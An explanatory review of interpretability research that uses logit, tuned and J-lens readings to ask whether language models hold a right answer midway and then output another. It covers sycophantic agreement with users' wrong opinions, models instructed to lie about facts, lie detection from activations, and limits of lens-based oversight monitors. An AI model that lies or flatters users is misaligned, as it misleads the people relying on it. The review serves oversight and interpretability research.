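Two lenses can disagree because of a small difference in rank. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), the J-lens ranked the correct token in the top ten on four prompts where direct projection, as in the logit lens, did not, and the reverse never happened. But on those prompts the token ranked 8th or 9th with the J-lens and 17th to 21st with direct projection, so direct projection placed it only a little below the cut-off. If both lenses were equally good, all four disagreements would still favor the same lens with probability $2 \times (1/2)^4 = 0.125$, so the difference isn't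 statistically significant.

Requiring every lens to agree would exclude many real intermediate results, because the tuned lens tends to skip to the final output. Agreement between the logit lens and the J-lens is more useful, although both rely on the model's unembedding and so could share some errors.

To exclude a default guess, a researcher can compare the token's score with its average at the same layer. If $p_{\ell}(w \mid x)$ is the probability that the lens gives token $w$ on prompt $x$, and $x'$ ranges over other prompts of the same kind, the comparison is

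$$s_{\ell}(w,x) = \log p_{\ell}(w \mid x) - \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\log p_{\ell}(w \mid x')\big].$$

For a standing guess such as "positive" on film reviews, $s$ is close to zero.

An even better comparison changes one detail of the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude a series of choices between A and B that ended in A. They told it that the last outcome had made it either happy or sad, and asked it to consider repeating its choice or switching. The prompt named both strategies, but words like "repeat" dominated the J-lens readings after "happy", and words like "switch" after "sad". Neither word frequency nor copying from the prompt explains the difference. Swapping the two strategies inside the model also reversed its choice in both directions.

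This is good evidence that a lens can read a decision before the model acts on it. However, only the strategy that Claude later followed appeared strongly, so the readings contain little trace of the option it didn't choose.

### Letting the model say it

One way to test whether a model could have output an overwritten token is to remove only the components that might have replaced it and keep the last few layers, so that the vector still reaches the unembedding in a format close to the usual one. This is better than stopping the model at the layer where the token appears. If stopping means applying the unembedding at that layer, the output is by definition the logit lens's top token, so it adds nothing to the logit lens reading. That token can also be an artefact, as "bridge" probably was when researchers stopped Llama 2 at layer 20.

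Even then, a word that appears after a removal may not have been a candidate before it. Gurnee and colleagues ablated the ten most active J-lens directions at each position while Claude read ordinary text. In the examples where this changed the prediction, Claude still wrote a plausible continuation, but based it on what is generally likely rather than on details it had inferred from the passage, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The new words were closer to default guesses than to candidates the ablated directions had suppressed. Researchers therefore also need to check that the same word doesn't appear when they remove something of similar size elsewhere.

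The token should also be a possible answer to the question. If Claude were stopped partway through "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" and said "spider", that wouldn't be an answer it had rejected, because "spider" isn't a number of legs. This example is hypothetical, since Gurnee and colleagues didn't stop Claude partway through that prompt.

### Swapping "spider" for "ant"

To find out what "spider" was doing, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged it for "ant". Let $V$ be a matrix whose two columns are the J-lens directions for the two words. The amounts of each direction in an activation $h$ are $c = V^{+}h$, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which allows for directions that aren't at right angles. If $c'$ is $c$ with its two entries exchanged, the new activation is

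$$h' = h + V(c' - c).$$

An activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" would end up with 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". Everything outside those two directions would stay the same.

After this swap at every token position, Claude's top output changed from "8" to "6". Claude was therefore using "spider" to look up the number of legs, so it was not an artefact or an unused association. The later layers required the result of that lookup rather than "spider" itself. Nothing in the experiment suggests that "spider" was ever a candidate for the next word.

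A planned word can look like a rejected one. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude the line "The soldier marched into the night" and read the J-lens at the start of the next line. It showed "fight", but Claude wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". A monitor that compared the reading with the next token would record that Claude had replaced "fight" with "Prepared", even though "fight" appeared at the end of the line. When they replaced the planned "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the planned rhyme also influenced the word before it.

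Gurnee and colleagues then tried 50 factual prompts with an unstated intermediate step. For each prompt, they swapped that step for a random one from the same category, and counted a success if the answer implied by the replacement became the top output. The swap succeeded on 54% of prompts in Claude Haiku 4.5 and on 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

A failed swap is difficult to interpret. In a broader test, the researchers used the same swap for several questions about each concept, so swapping "France" for "China" should change the capital, the language and the continent. Of 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 succeeded at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of 48 country swaps succeeded, but none of the 48 number swaps did. Swaps failed more often when the original concept was only weakly present along its J-lens direction.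 Claude may represent small numbers in a part of the activation that the J-lens doesn't read, or along slightly different directions.

Nanda adds that J-lens directions are noisy, so removing one usually removes only part of the concept. A stronger intervention removes more of the concept but also adds more noise. So if changing a token's direction has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the model wasn't using the concept.

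### Did the swap change the step or the answer?

A swap could also succeed because the "spider" direction contains some "8" and the "ant" direction some "6", so that swapping them changes the answer directly. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped either the intermediate concepts or the answers themselves at different depths. The intermediate swap took effect a median of about 17% earlier. If it had worked through a hidden trace of the answer, it would have taken effect at the same depth as the answer swap, so this is good evidence that Claude used the intermediate concept before it had computed the answer.

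Nanda considers a related possibility, using the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The model might work out in parallel that the answer is something French and that it is a capital city, then add the two together to get Paris, without ever identifying France as a separate step. Swapping "France" would still work, because it would change the general French component, but swapping "Paris" should then work about as well at the same layers. This possibility could explain his team's results on Qwen, but not those on Claude, where swapping the answer was less effective in the middle layers.

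Gurnee and colleagues also checked how much of the effect depended on the verbalizable part of an activation, the part that a few J-lens directions can reproduce. To get a representation of each concept that didn't come from the lens, they averaged Claude's activations over prompts that implied the concept in different ways, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. They split the result into a verbalizable part, made from 25 J-lens directions, and a remainder. The verbalizable part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variance. The table shows the results on 90 prompts.

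| What the researchers swapped | Answer changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| J-lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| Verbalizable part of the averaged representation | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the verbalizable part held at its original value | 6% |

The drop from 28% to 6% suggests that the remainder worked mostly by causing later layers to write the new concept in verbalizable form. So for this kind of question, the lens captures most of what determines the answer, even though it misses most of the activation.

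### A readable word with no effect

The same readable word can make no difference on other tasks. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Spanish passages that never named their language, followed by different kinds of task. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readings about equally often for every kind of task. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the positions of the question.

| Task | Original output | Output after the swap |
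|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through (it does) | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the answers to the first four kinds of question followed the swap on essentially every trial, but the swap had little effect on continuing the passage or detecting the change of language. Hugging Face's explanatory article *J-Space* describes two routes for using the same fact, only one of which the swap disrupts.

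The swap didn't alter the passage, so Claude could probably still get the language from there when it continued the text. But "Spanish" was just as readable at the question in that task as in the others, and replacing it changed almost nothing. A monitor that detected "Spanish" would have correctly identified what the model represented, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that the word was influencing the output, and the same could be true of a more worrying word.

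A model can also use information that the J-lens doesn't show, so a missing reading is not evidence that the model lacks the information. When Claude continued text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right places, so it must have been tracking their length, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens readings. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap had no effect on where Claude broke its lines.

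### Finding a component that lowers the word

A candidate can lose first place without anything acting against it. In the GPT-2 experiments by Geva and colleagues, MLPs hardly lowered the average losing token, and its competitors simply gained more. To call a token rejected, a researcher has to find a later component $C$ that lowers that token in particular. Let $z_w$ be the token's normal score at the output, and $z_w^{-C}$ its score after an average value has replaced the output of $C$. With a set $U$ of other possible answers for comparison, the specific effect is

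$$S_C(w) = \big(z_w^{-C} - z_w\big) - \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U}\big(z_u^{-C} - z_u\big).$$

If $C$ lowers every answer equally, $S_C(w)$ is zero and the order of the answers doesn't change. A large positive value means $C$ lowered $w$ more than the other answers. Removing $C$ fully restores $w$ only if $w$ also becomes the top output.

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) comes fairly close to showing that an overwritten prediction was considered and rejected, in models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Its prompts repeat one name when the correct next word is another, as in "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The researchers replaced each attention head's output in turn with an average, and selected the head whose replacement most weakened the model's preference for the correct name. In all three models, the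 selected head attended strongly to the second mention of the repeated name (93% of its attention in the smallest model, 34% and 53% in the others), and its output pointed in a direction that lowers that name's score.

This is strong evidence that the heads act against a particular word. It isn't a complete restoration, because a weaker preference for "Mary" doesn't mean the model would say "John". The researchers also picked each head for having the largest effect, which tends to exaggerate that effect. These heads, like the one that suppresses "love" after "All's fair in love and", lower the word because it repeats something, not because it is false or harmful.

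A word may have been suppressed even if disabling one component doesn't restore it, because several components may suppress the same word. McDougall and colleagues also found that copy suppression is involved in backup behaviour, where other parts of a model compensate for a component that researchers have disabled.

A component might also clear away an intermediate result once the model has used it. If researchers found a head that suppressed "spider" after Claude had retrieved "8", they would still need to show that "spider" had been a candidate answer.

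### Naming France and avoiding it

The closest experiment to a real rejection is in an appendix to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Gurnee and colleagues wrote sentences that implied something without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a climb up a famous iron tower. They asked Claude either to name the country or to name a country that the sentence was *not* describing. They kept 63 items on which Claude gave the implied answer a probability of at least 85% when asked for it and at most 15% when asked to avoid it.

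They then ablated the J-lens direction for the implied answer at two depths. At layers 75–92 on their 0–100 scale, this made Claude less likely to say "France" under either instruction, as expected if those layers were preparing the word for output. At layers 38–54, it made almost no difference when Claude had to name France, but it made Claude roughly five times as likely to say "France" when it had to avoid doing so.

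Because the researchers had selected items on which Claude rarely failed, almost any disturbance could have increased the failures. So they also ablated the direction for another concept from the same category by the same amount. This had a significantly smaller effect, so the result depends specifically on the avoided concept and not just on damage to the model.

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a psychology test in which people either give a suggested answer or deliberately give a different one. In the commentary's interpretation, Claude uses the representation in those layers to suppress a response that would otherwise come readily, much as the prefrontal cortex does in humans and other primates.

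The comparison is reasonable, although here, unlike in copy suppression, Claude avoids "France" because of what the sentence means and what the instruction requires. The "France" that a lens reads at layers 38–54 seems to work more like a note of what to avoid, while other information in the sentence, such as the croissants and the tower, continues to favour France. It probably isn't a draft answer that Claude later discarded, because removing a draft should have made "France" less likely.

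The experiment also doesn't identify the component that makes "France" less likely, or show that the model would usually output "France" without it. If the probability of failure started at 3%, for example, a fivefold increase would raise it to only 15%. Claude was following an explicit instruction, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would suppress an answer without being told to.

### What "considered" should mean

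When people ask whether a model considered giving a different answer, they mean at least that it represented a concept as a possible answer. "Considered" can also defensibly mean only that the model represented a concept and that the concept affected the output. Claude considered "spider" in this weaker sense.

A lens can't show on its own that a prediction was considered and rejected, because it lists concepts without their roles. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a reading with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. Likewise, "France" would look the same in a list whether it was the leading answer or the one to avoid.

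A word that ranks high in the J-lens also need not have been a candidate for the next position. Yan and colleagues describe the lens's reading as an expectation over anticipated outputs, including outputs much later in the text. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues added the "lightning" direction to a user's message. Claude didn't say "lightning" in its reply until the conversation reached the question of what thought it had detected.

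Considering something usually also involves comparing it with an alternative. Claude can at least represent two things at once. When Gurnee and colleagues asked it to concentrate on two unrelated topics while copying a sentence, words for both often appeared at the same token. The second topic was present at 46% of the tokens where the first was, close to the 53% expected if neither affected the other. When they asked Claude to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, the order of the candidates in the J-lens readings closely matched their order in the output probabilities. But every language model ranks possible next words, and a lower rank doesn't mean that the model considered and rejected a word.

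In their part of the same commentary, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, distinguish three claims. The weakest is that some representations are available for reasoning and report, and they find the evidence for this strong. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and how it affects the rest of the model. They find the evidence for this suggestive but incomplete. The strongest is that the stream also has the features of a global workspace, as described in neuroscience, such as broadcasting the same information to many specialised modules. A unified stream would make it more plausible that a model compares several answers, although a simpler circuit could also compare two.

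For oversight, we can say a model considered an output if it represented that output as a possible answer to the prompt, in a form that could have led it to give that answer. The five tests don't require the model to be aware of the alternatives as a person might be. They also don't depend on whether language models have subjective experience, about which Butlin and colleagues remain highly uncertain.

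Showing that a model rejected a prediction requires an additional comparison, because a component might lower an answer for a reason unrelated to the one an overseer suspects. If a model seems to have suppressed an answer because it was harmful, a researcher could change the prompt so that the same answer is harmless and check whether the later component stops lowering it.

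## Why do models sometimes hold the right answer midway and then say something else?

Researchers have found right answers inside models that went on to give wrong ones, but they have rarely shown that a model rejected the right answer. In some cases, the later layers raised a wrong answer above the right one. In others, the right answer didn't rank first at any layer, or it was found at an earlier position in the text than the one where the model answered.

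Most of the evidence comes from four situations: prompts that contain false examples, questions about how often a letter occurs in a word, users who state a wrong opinion, and instructions to lie. For each situation, the table shows how far the right answer has passed the five tests for being a prediction that the model considered and rejected.

| Situation | Appears beyond controls and with two lenses | Depends on the prompt | Model gives it after an intervention | Changing it changes the output | A later component lowers it in particular |
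|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False examples | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Not tested | Not shown |
| Counting letters | Not shown | Yes, with a probe | Not tested | Not tested | Partly |
| A user's wrong opinion | No | Doesn't apply | Yes | Doesn't apply | Only after "Are you sure?" |
| An instruction to lie | Not shown | Yes | Yes | Not tested | Not shown |

### False examples in the prompt

A language model can learn a classification task from a few examples in the prompt, but it often copies their mistakes too. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave 11 models up to 40 labelled texts, followed by a new text to label. In one version, every example had the right label. In the other, the researchers shifted all the labels, so that "positive" texts might be labelled "neutral", "neutral" texts "negative", and "negative" texts "positive".

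GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, was 28 points less accurate with 40 false examples than with 40 true ones. In tasks with more than two labels, it chose the shifted label more often as the number of false examples grew, so random errors alone don't explain the drop.

The researchers then used the logit lens to score the model's guess after each layer. In the early layers, accuracy was similar with true and false examples. It then diverged sharply at what Halawi and colleagues call the critical layers. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the split came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that, accuracy tended to rise with true examples and fall with false ones. Belrose and colleagues later found the same pattern in other models with the tuned lens, so it isn't specific to the logit lens.

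The next table shows average accuracy on 14 datasets for three of the models. The researchers removed components after layer 16 in GPT-J, layer 30 in GPT2-XL and layer 32 in GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters.

| Model | Examples | Full model | No late layers | No late attention | No late MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | False | 37.4% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 38.0% |
| GPT-J | True | 65.5% | 64.0% | 64.5% | 65.8% |
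| GPT2-XL | False | 42.0% | 44.6% | 46.1% | 42.9% |
| GPT2-XL | True | 54.2% | 53.7% | 54.1% | 52.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | False | 45.2% | 46.1% | 44.4% | 44.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | True | 61.7% | 62.2% | 60.9% | 56.8% |

In GPT-J, removing the late layers raised accuracy by about 10 points with false examples and lowered it by only 1.5 points with true ones. That result is just what the logit lens shows at layer 16. Removing only the late attention is a real intervention, and it worked almost as well. But GPT-J is the most favourable case. The gain in GPT-NeoX was 0.9 points, which could easily be chance because each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

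A midway guess can also be right by luck, especially when there are few options. Suppose a task has $m$ labels, the model's final answer is wrong, and a middle layer ranked a different label first. If that label was a random pick from the others, the chance that it was right is

$$\frac{1}{m-1}.$$

When a model's final answer is wrong and its middle layer favored a different label, that label may be right by chance. If there are four labels, a random pick from the other three is right one time in three. If there are only two, the middle layer's label must be right. For example, if "positive" is the wrong answer, the only other label is correct, even if the middle layer was no better than a coin toss. Right answers among a model's replaced guesses are therefore weak evidence that the middle layer had found the answer, unless it beats chance on all the prompts, including those where the final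 answer was right.

With false examples, GPT-J's middle layers beat chance, but not by much. Six of the 14 datasets have two labels and the other eight have at least three, so random guessing would average at most about 40%. At layer 16, GPT-J scored 47.7% with false examples and 64% with true ones, so more than half of the accuracy loss from false examples had already occurred by then. For many prompts, GPT-J did not have the right answer at layer 16, so the later layers could not have replaced it.

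Two details suggest that the right answers at that depth were not default guesses. The researchers adjusted for each label's usual probability on the dataset, so a general preference for "positive" didn't raise the model's score. They also replaced "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B" on a set of film reviews. Even though the examples were false, the middle layers did better than chance with the ordinary labels but not with the letters, so their success depended on what the labels mean.

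That result also suggests that a favourable review makes the word "positive" more likely however the examples are labelled, and that later layers then continue the pattern in the examples. If so, the middle layers had the right label because the examples had not yet had their full effect. Whether the final answer is a mistake is also debatable, since the shifted label is the natural continuation of the prompt.

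To find out how the false labels get in, Halawi and colleagues looked for attention heads that copy them. For each head, they added up its attention $a_i$ from the new text to the label of each example $i$, and compared examples of the same class with the rest:

$$\mathrm{PM} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{same class}} a_i \;-\; \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{other classes}} a_i.$$

A head scores highly if, given "beet", it attends to the false label "sport" after "tomato" and "garlic", but not to the labels after animals. The researchers call the high-scoring heads false induction heads. The scores were low in early layers and rose around the critical layers.

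Using only a toy dataset of vegetables, sports and animals, the researchers picked the top five heads in GPT-J and set their output to zero. Across the 14 real datasets, this closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between true and false examples, with little loss of accuracy on true ones. Removing five random heads had almost no effect. When only half of the examples were false, the gap closed by an average of 15%, and on some datasets it widened. Setting a head to zero can also give later layers inputs unlike any they normally receive, so these figures may understate the heads' role.

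On average, the five heads raised the false label's score by 6.5 more than the true label's, compared with about zero for random heads. This is good evidence that late attention brings in the wrong answer, but it doesn't show that the heads respond to the right answer or lower its score because of its content. Halawi and colleagues also found that stopping at the critical layer improved accuracy on most datasets even when the examples were true, so some of the harm from late layers has a cause other than false information.

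### Counting letters

Small open models often can't say how many times a letter occurs in a word. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so random guessing would score 33%. The base models scored close to that, and most of the instruction-tuned models scored around 40%. Base Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered 1, while Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

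The models nevertheless contained the information needed for the answer. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property from an activation, to read how many times a given letter occurs in a word. At the last token of the word, the probes were right more than 80% of the time in most layers of every model, on words they hadn't seen in training. At the last token of the prompt, where the model has to answer, accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80%. The probes did about as well on prompts that the model got wrong.

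Datta and colleagues use a separate probe for each letter, and the probe for "p" can read the number of p's in "apple" from the representation of the word. The model still has to pick out the letter in the question and turn its count into a digit, so the probes don't quite support their conclusion that the models compute the right answer and then fail to express it. Halawi and colleagues also point out that any probe can succeed by using a direction that the rest of the model ignores, whereas an accurate logit-lens reading at least lies along a direction that the unembedding uses.

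To find where the right answer loses, the researchers used the logit lens to track the gap

$$\Delta_p = p(\text{predicted count}) - p(\text{right count})$$

through the layers, on about 100 prompts that the model got wrong. In Qwen2.5-3B, the MLP in the next-to-last layer widened the gap by about 4 percentage points, the attention in the last layer by 9, and the last MLP by 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all of the effect came from the last MLP, at about 7.5 points. Larger and instruction-tuned versions showed a similar pattern.

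The researchers call this suppression, but the gap can grow even while the right answer is becoming more likely. If a layer raises the right count from 5% to 30% and a wrong count from 5% to 50%, the gap grows from 0 to 20 points, although the right count has become six times as likely. Some growth is also unavoidable in this test. The gap is near zero while neither count has much probability, and it must be positive at the output because the researchers selected prompts that the model got wrong.

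Patching gives better evidence that part of the model works against the right count. Datta and colleagues ran pairs of prompts that differed in the word or the letter, and copied the output of one attention head at a time from the first run into the second. In Qwen2.5-3B, copying the output of one late head moved the model away from the first prompt's right answer by 10–15% of the difference between the two runs. So on average, that head works against the right count. But they used only pairs in which the model favoured the right count on the first prompt, so the head's effect was usually too small to change the answer.

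No one has yet removed the late components to see whether the models would then count correctly. Until then, the simplest explanation for Qwen's errors is that its last layers raise a default guess of "1" above a count that was never strongly represented as an answer.

### Why some components lower right answers

A component can suppress right answers on one task because, in ordinary text, it more often suppresses wrong ones. The best-understood example is an attention head in GPT-2 Small that makes "love" less likely as the next word after "All's fair in love and". McDougall and colleagues studied what this head does across the model's whole range of text.

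From the model's weights, they calculated how the head would treat each token in the vocabulary. For about 85% of tokens, attending to the token makes it one of the ten that the head lowers most. For about 96%, when the model is predicting the token, the head attends more strongly to an earlier copy of it than to any other token. They then deleted everything the head does except copy suppression. If $D_{\text{kept}}$ is the average change in the model's predictions after this deletion, and $D_{\text{removed}}$ is the change after removing the head's direct effect entirely, the share of its behaviour that copy suppression explains is

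$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}} = 76.9\%.$$

The attention head makes GPT-2 better at predicting text, because a word that has just appeared often seems likely to come next when it isn't. In the passage "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", for example, the head lowers the probability of "Adobe", which raises the probability of "passwords".

On some narrow tasks, the same behaviour does harm. In the sentence about John giving Mary a drink, the right answer, "Mary", is already in the text. Other heads copy it forward as the prediction, and the copy-suppression head makes it less likely, because that head responds only to the repetition and doesn't detect that "Mary" is right. Researchers who had studied only sentences like this one had found heads that systematically favoured the wrong name, and couldn't explain why a model would have them.

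Copy suppression also explains part of the backup behaviour that complicates removal experiments. When McDougall and colleagues removed the three main heads that copy "Mary", the suppressing heads had less to suppress, so the score for "Mary" fell by less than expected. This reduced suppression accounted for 39% of the compensation they observed.

*Copying Before Suppression* shows how suppression can help the right answer win. The paper tested Pythia models at successive points in training on the same kind of sentence, where mature models make "John", the repeated name, less likely. Early on, the models had heads that copied the repeated name but almost no suppression. At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model ranked the right name above the repeated one only 32% of the time, which is below chance, even though its predictions of ordinary text were steadily improving. The head that would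 later suppress "John" directed less than 1% of its attention to the repeated mention.

As that head developed, accuracy rose to nearly 100%. When the researchers copied the head's final parameters into the early model, they recovered 35% to 68% of the improvement that training eventually produced, across three model sizes. Late suppression is part of how these models get the answer right, so a monitor can't treat it as a sign that something has gone wrong.

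### A user's wrong opinion

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. It looks like a case of a model holding the right answer and then replacing it, since many models answer a question correctly until the user suggests otherwise. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When the prompt included a wrong answer from the user, in a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", the models chose that answer 63.7% of the time on average. That figure includes questions that a model would have got wrong anyway.

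The researchers then applied the logit lens to Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. When the prompt contained no opinion, no option clearly led until about layer 16, after which the right answer pulled ahead. When the prompt included the user's opinion, the user's answer pulled ahead at about the same depth and was dominant by layer 19, and the right answer never had a strong lead. Despite the paper's title, these readings suggest that the opinion kept the right answer from forming, and Wang and colleagues say so in their analysis.

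They also tried to show that the late layers cause the agreement. Replacing Llama's activation at layer 32 with its activation on the prompt without an opinion cut agreement by 36%. But layer 32 is the last layer, so this is nearly the same as replacing the model's output with its output for that prompt. It doesn't show where the opinion took effect.

A replication from September 2026 locates the effect much better. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, kept only questions that a model answered correctly on its own and incorrectly after the user stated an opinion. They patched Llama 3.1 8B one layer at a time, copying the activation at the last token from the plain prompt into the prompt with the opinion. If $\Delta$ is the score of the right answer minus the score of the user's answer, the share of the difference that a patch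 at layer $\ell$ restores is

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}(\ell) - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}.$$

As a control, they used a prompt that left out the opinion and swapped two letters, so that the right answer moved from D to B, for example. Patching this prompt had almost no effect before layer 17, so the model doesn't choose a letter before then. Patching the prompt that included the opinion began to restore the right answer at about layer 12. Between layers 12 and 16, the vector already contained something that would lead the model to the user's answer, but the logit lens still gave each option a probability close to 25%.

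Early attention heads therefore carry the user's opinion to the last token before later heads retrieve an answer, and the answer they retrieve is the user's. When Chen and colleagues removed a small set of the early heads, Llama mostly stopped agreeing with wrong opinions and still answered plain questions almost as well. Eight of the ten most important heads were the same for open questions without answer letters. The results for Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B were similar, except that more heads were involved. The model can clearly give the right answer without the opinion's influence, but in a normal run, no right answer forms midway for later layers to overwrite.

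The tuned lens shows the same pattern. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a tuned lens for each of three open models and compared the score of the model's original answer with that of the answer the prompt suggested. In Qwen2.5-7B, the two scores were about equal through the early and middle layers, and the model favored one answer only in the late layers.

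Feng and colleagues also found that the preference can change while a model writes out its reasoning. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that Qwen2.5-7B had originally got right, the model adopted the suggestion 38% of the time if it answered directly and 8% if it reasoned first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet adopted the suggestion more often when it reasoned first, 17% of the time compared with 8%. For a model that reasons before answering, a reading taken at the start of the reply can therefore predict its final answer poorly.

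Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that models do recognise the error. He studied twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and ranked each model's attention heads twice, first by how differently they behaved for true and false statements, then by how differently they behaved for right and wrong opinions from a user. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads were the same in both rankings. Removing the shared heads from Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of agreement with wrong opinions from 28% to 81%, but its accuracy at judging isolated statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%.

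This is good evidence that something in Gemma tracks whether the user is wrong and normally helps the model disagree. But a model can have a signal that "Sydney" is the wrong capital of Australia without predicting "Canberra". Removing the heads also doesn't show that the model had rejected a right answer, because it made the model less truthful. Removing a component that suppressed the truth would have made it more truthful.

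Pandey's results and those of Chen and colleagues can both be true, because a vector can contain a sign that the user is wrong without containing the right answer in a form the unembedding can read. Pandey also found that a lens is less useful for this in larger models. The difference that the logit lens showed in the middle layers was large in Gemma-2-2B but absent in Llama-3.1-70B, although the larger model still had the shared heads.

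*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) proposes that agreeing with a user forces a reasoning model to suppress its knowledge, and that this leaves traces in its activations. In four models, points in the reasoning linked to agreement were easier to identify from activations than points linked to correct answers, by 3 to 13.5 percentage points. This is consistent with the proposal, but Chen and colleagues found that activations encode the user's opinion, which could also explain the difference without any suppression.

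The strongest evidence of suppression comes from a different kind of pressure, where the user responds to a correct answer by asking only "Are you sure?" without suggesting another. Chen and colleagues found that a separate set of attention heads then suppresses the original answer and promotes a new one. The model was clearly able to give the right answer, because it had already done so.

Even so, the heads may be responding to the challenge, regardless of whether the answer was correct. "Are you sure?" implies that the previous answer was wrong, so a model that lowers the probability of any challenged answer would behave in the same way. Researchers could test this by starting from a wrong answer and checking whether the same heads lower its probability by as much.

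### An instruction to lie

A model told to lie usually has to compute the true answer to avoid giving it. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) told Llama 3.1 8B to lie and asked it for the capital of Australia. The logit lens decoded the late layers at the question mark to "Canberra". At one of the few formatting tokens that separate the user's question from a chat model's reply, it decoded them to candidate lies, including "Sydney" and "Perth". At the last token before the reply, the model had selected "Melbourne".

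The readings show that the model retrieved the right answer, "Canberra", after it had read the instruction to lie, but not that it then rejected that answer. "Canberra" and "Melbourne" appeared at different positions. "Canberra" appeared at the question mark, where the last layer replaced it with the marker that ends the user's message. That marker has to come next whether or not the model is lying. Huan and colleagues saw the same kind of early answer when they asked the model to tell the truth.

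Interventions restored the truth more fully here than in the other situations. In tests on 200 prompts, the researchers set the MLPs at the formatting tokens to zero, a few layers at a time. In roughly the first half of the network, this often made the model tell the truth and had little effect on honest answers. Removing 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads reduced its rate of false answers to about its rate of honest mistakes. The researchers chose those heads one by one for having the largest effect, on questions where the model almost always lied when told to and rarely made mistakes otherwise.

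This doesn't show that the 12 heads suppress the truth, because removing heads that carry the instruction to lie would have the same effect. Without access to the word "lie", the model would just answer the question. The formatting tokens collect the subject of the question at around layer 10 and the word "lie" at around layers 11 and 12, and the last token collects the result at around layer 13. To show suppression, researchers would have to find a component that makes "Canberra" less likely at the position where the model answers, after the model has retrieved it.

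### Truths that a lens can't read

If a lying model computes the truth and then suppresses it, its middle layers should often decode to the truth. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) tested this on small GPT-2 models. He trained one model to answer factual questions correctly unless the prompt contained a trigger word, and wrongly if it did. He trained another only on the wrong answers, as an example of a model that is wrong without lying.

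The logit lens recovered the truth for only one to three of the 20 test facts (5% to 15%). Nyoma got a more useful measure by counting how many different tokens ranked first across the upper layers, regardless of which tokens they were. In GPT-2 Small, this count was higher for lies than for honest answers (AUC 0.92) or for the other model's wrong answers (AUC 0.97).

However, only the prompts that called for a lie contained the trigger word, so that unusual word itself might have caused some of the instability. A better control would include prompts with an equally unusual word that didn't call for a lie.

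Nyoma then studied lying in Qwen and Phi-3 models that had no special training, using a related measure of how spread out the activations are. The measure was higher for the lie than for the honest answer on every fact, but he tested only 18, 40 and 34 facts in the three models. All the lies in that experiment came from the same kind of role-play prompt, which was longer than a plain question. Padding the honest prompts to the same length reduced the difference in one Qwen model but didn't remove it. When models invented their own lies in a bluffing game, the measure again separated every lie from the truth, on 24 facts in one model and 11 in the other. The measure probably detects something about instructed deception, but the samples are too small and too similar to show how well it would work elsewhere.

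One of several possible explanations for the low recovery rate on GPT-2 is that the truth was present in a format the lens can't read but a probe might have detected. The user's opinion in Llama was in such a format between layers 12 and 16. Nyoma favours this kind of explanation, but it is less convincing for GPT-2 than for some other models because the logit lens works fairly well on ordinary GPT-2 models.

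The model could also have represented the right answer at another position. A lens applied only where the reply begins would have missed "Canberra" at the question mark, and the letter counts were likewise easier to read at the word than at the end of the prompt. Or the model may have represented only that its answer was false, not which answer was right, as the shared heads in Pandey's experiments seem to do.

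A fourth possibility is that the model never retrieved the right answer. Nyoma's model had learned the right answers, so its weights contained them, but the trigger could have led it directly to a wrong one, as a user's opinion does in Llama. In that case, no method of reading the activations would find the right answer.

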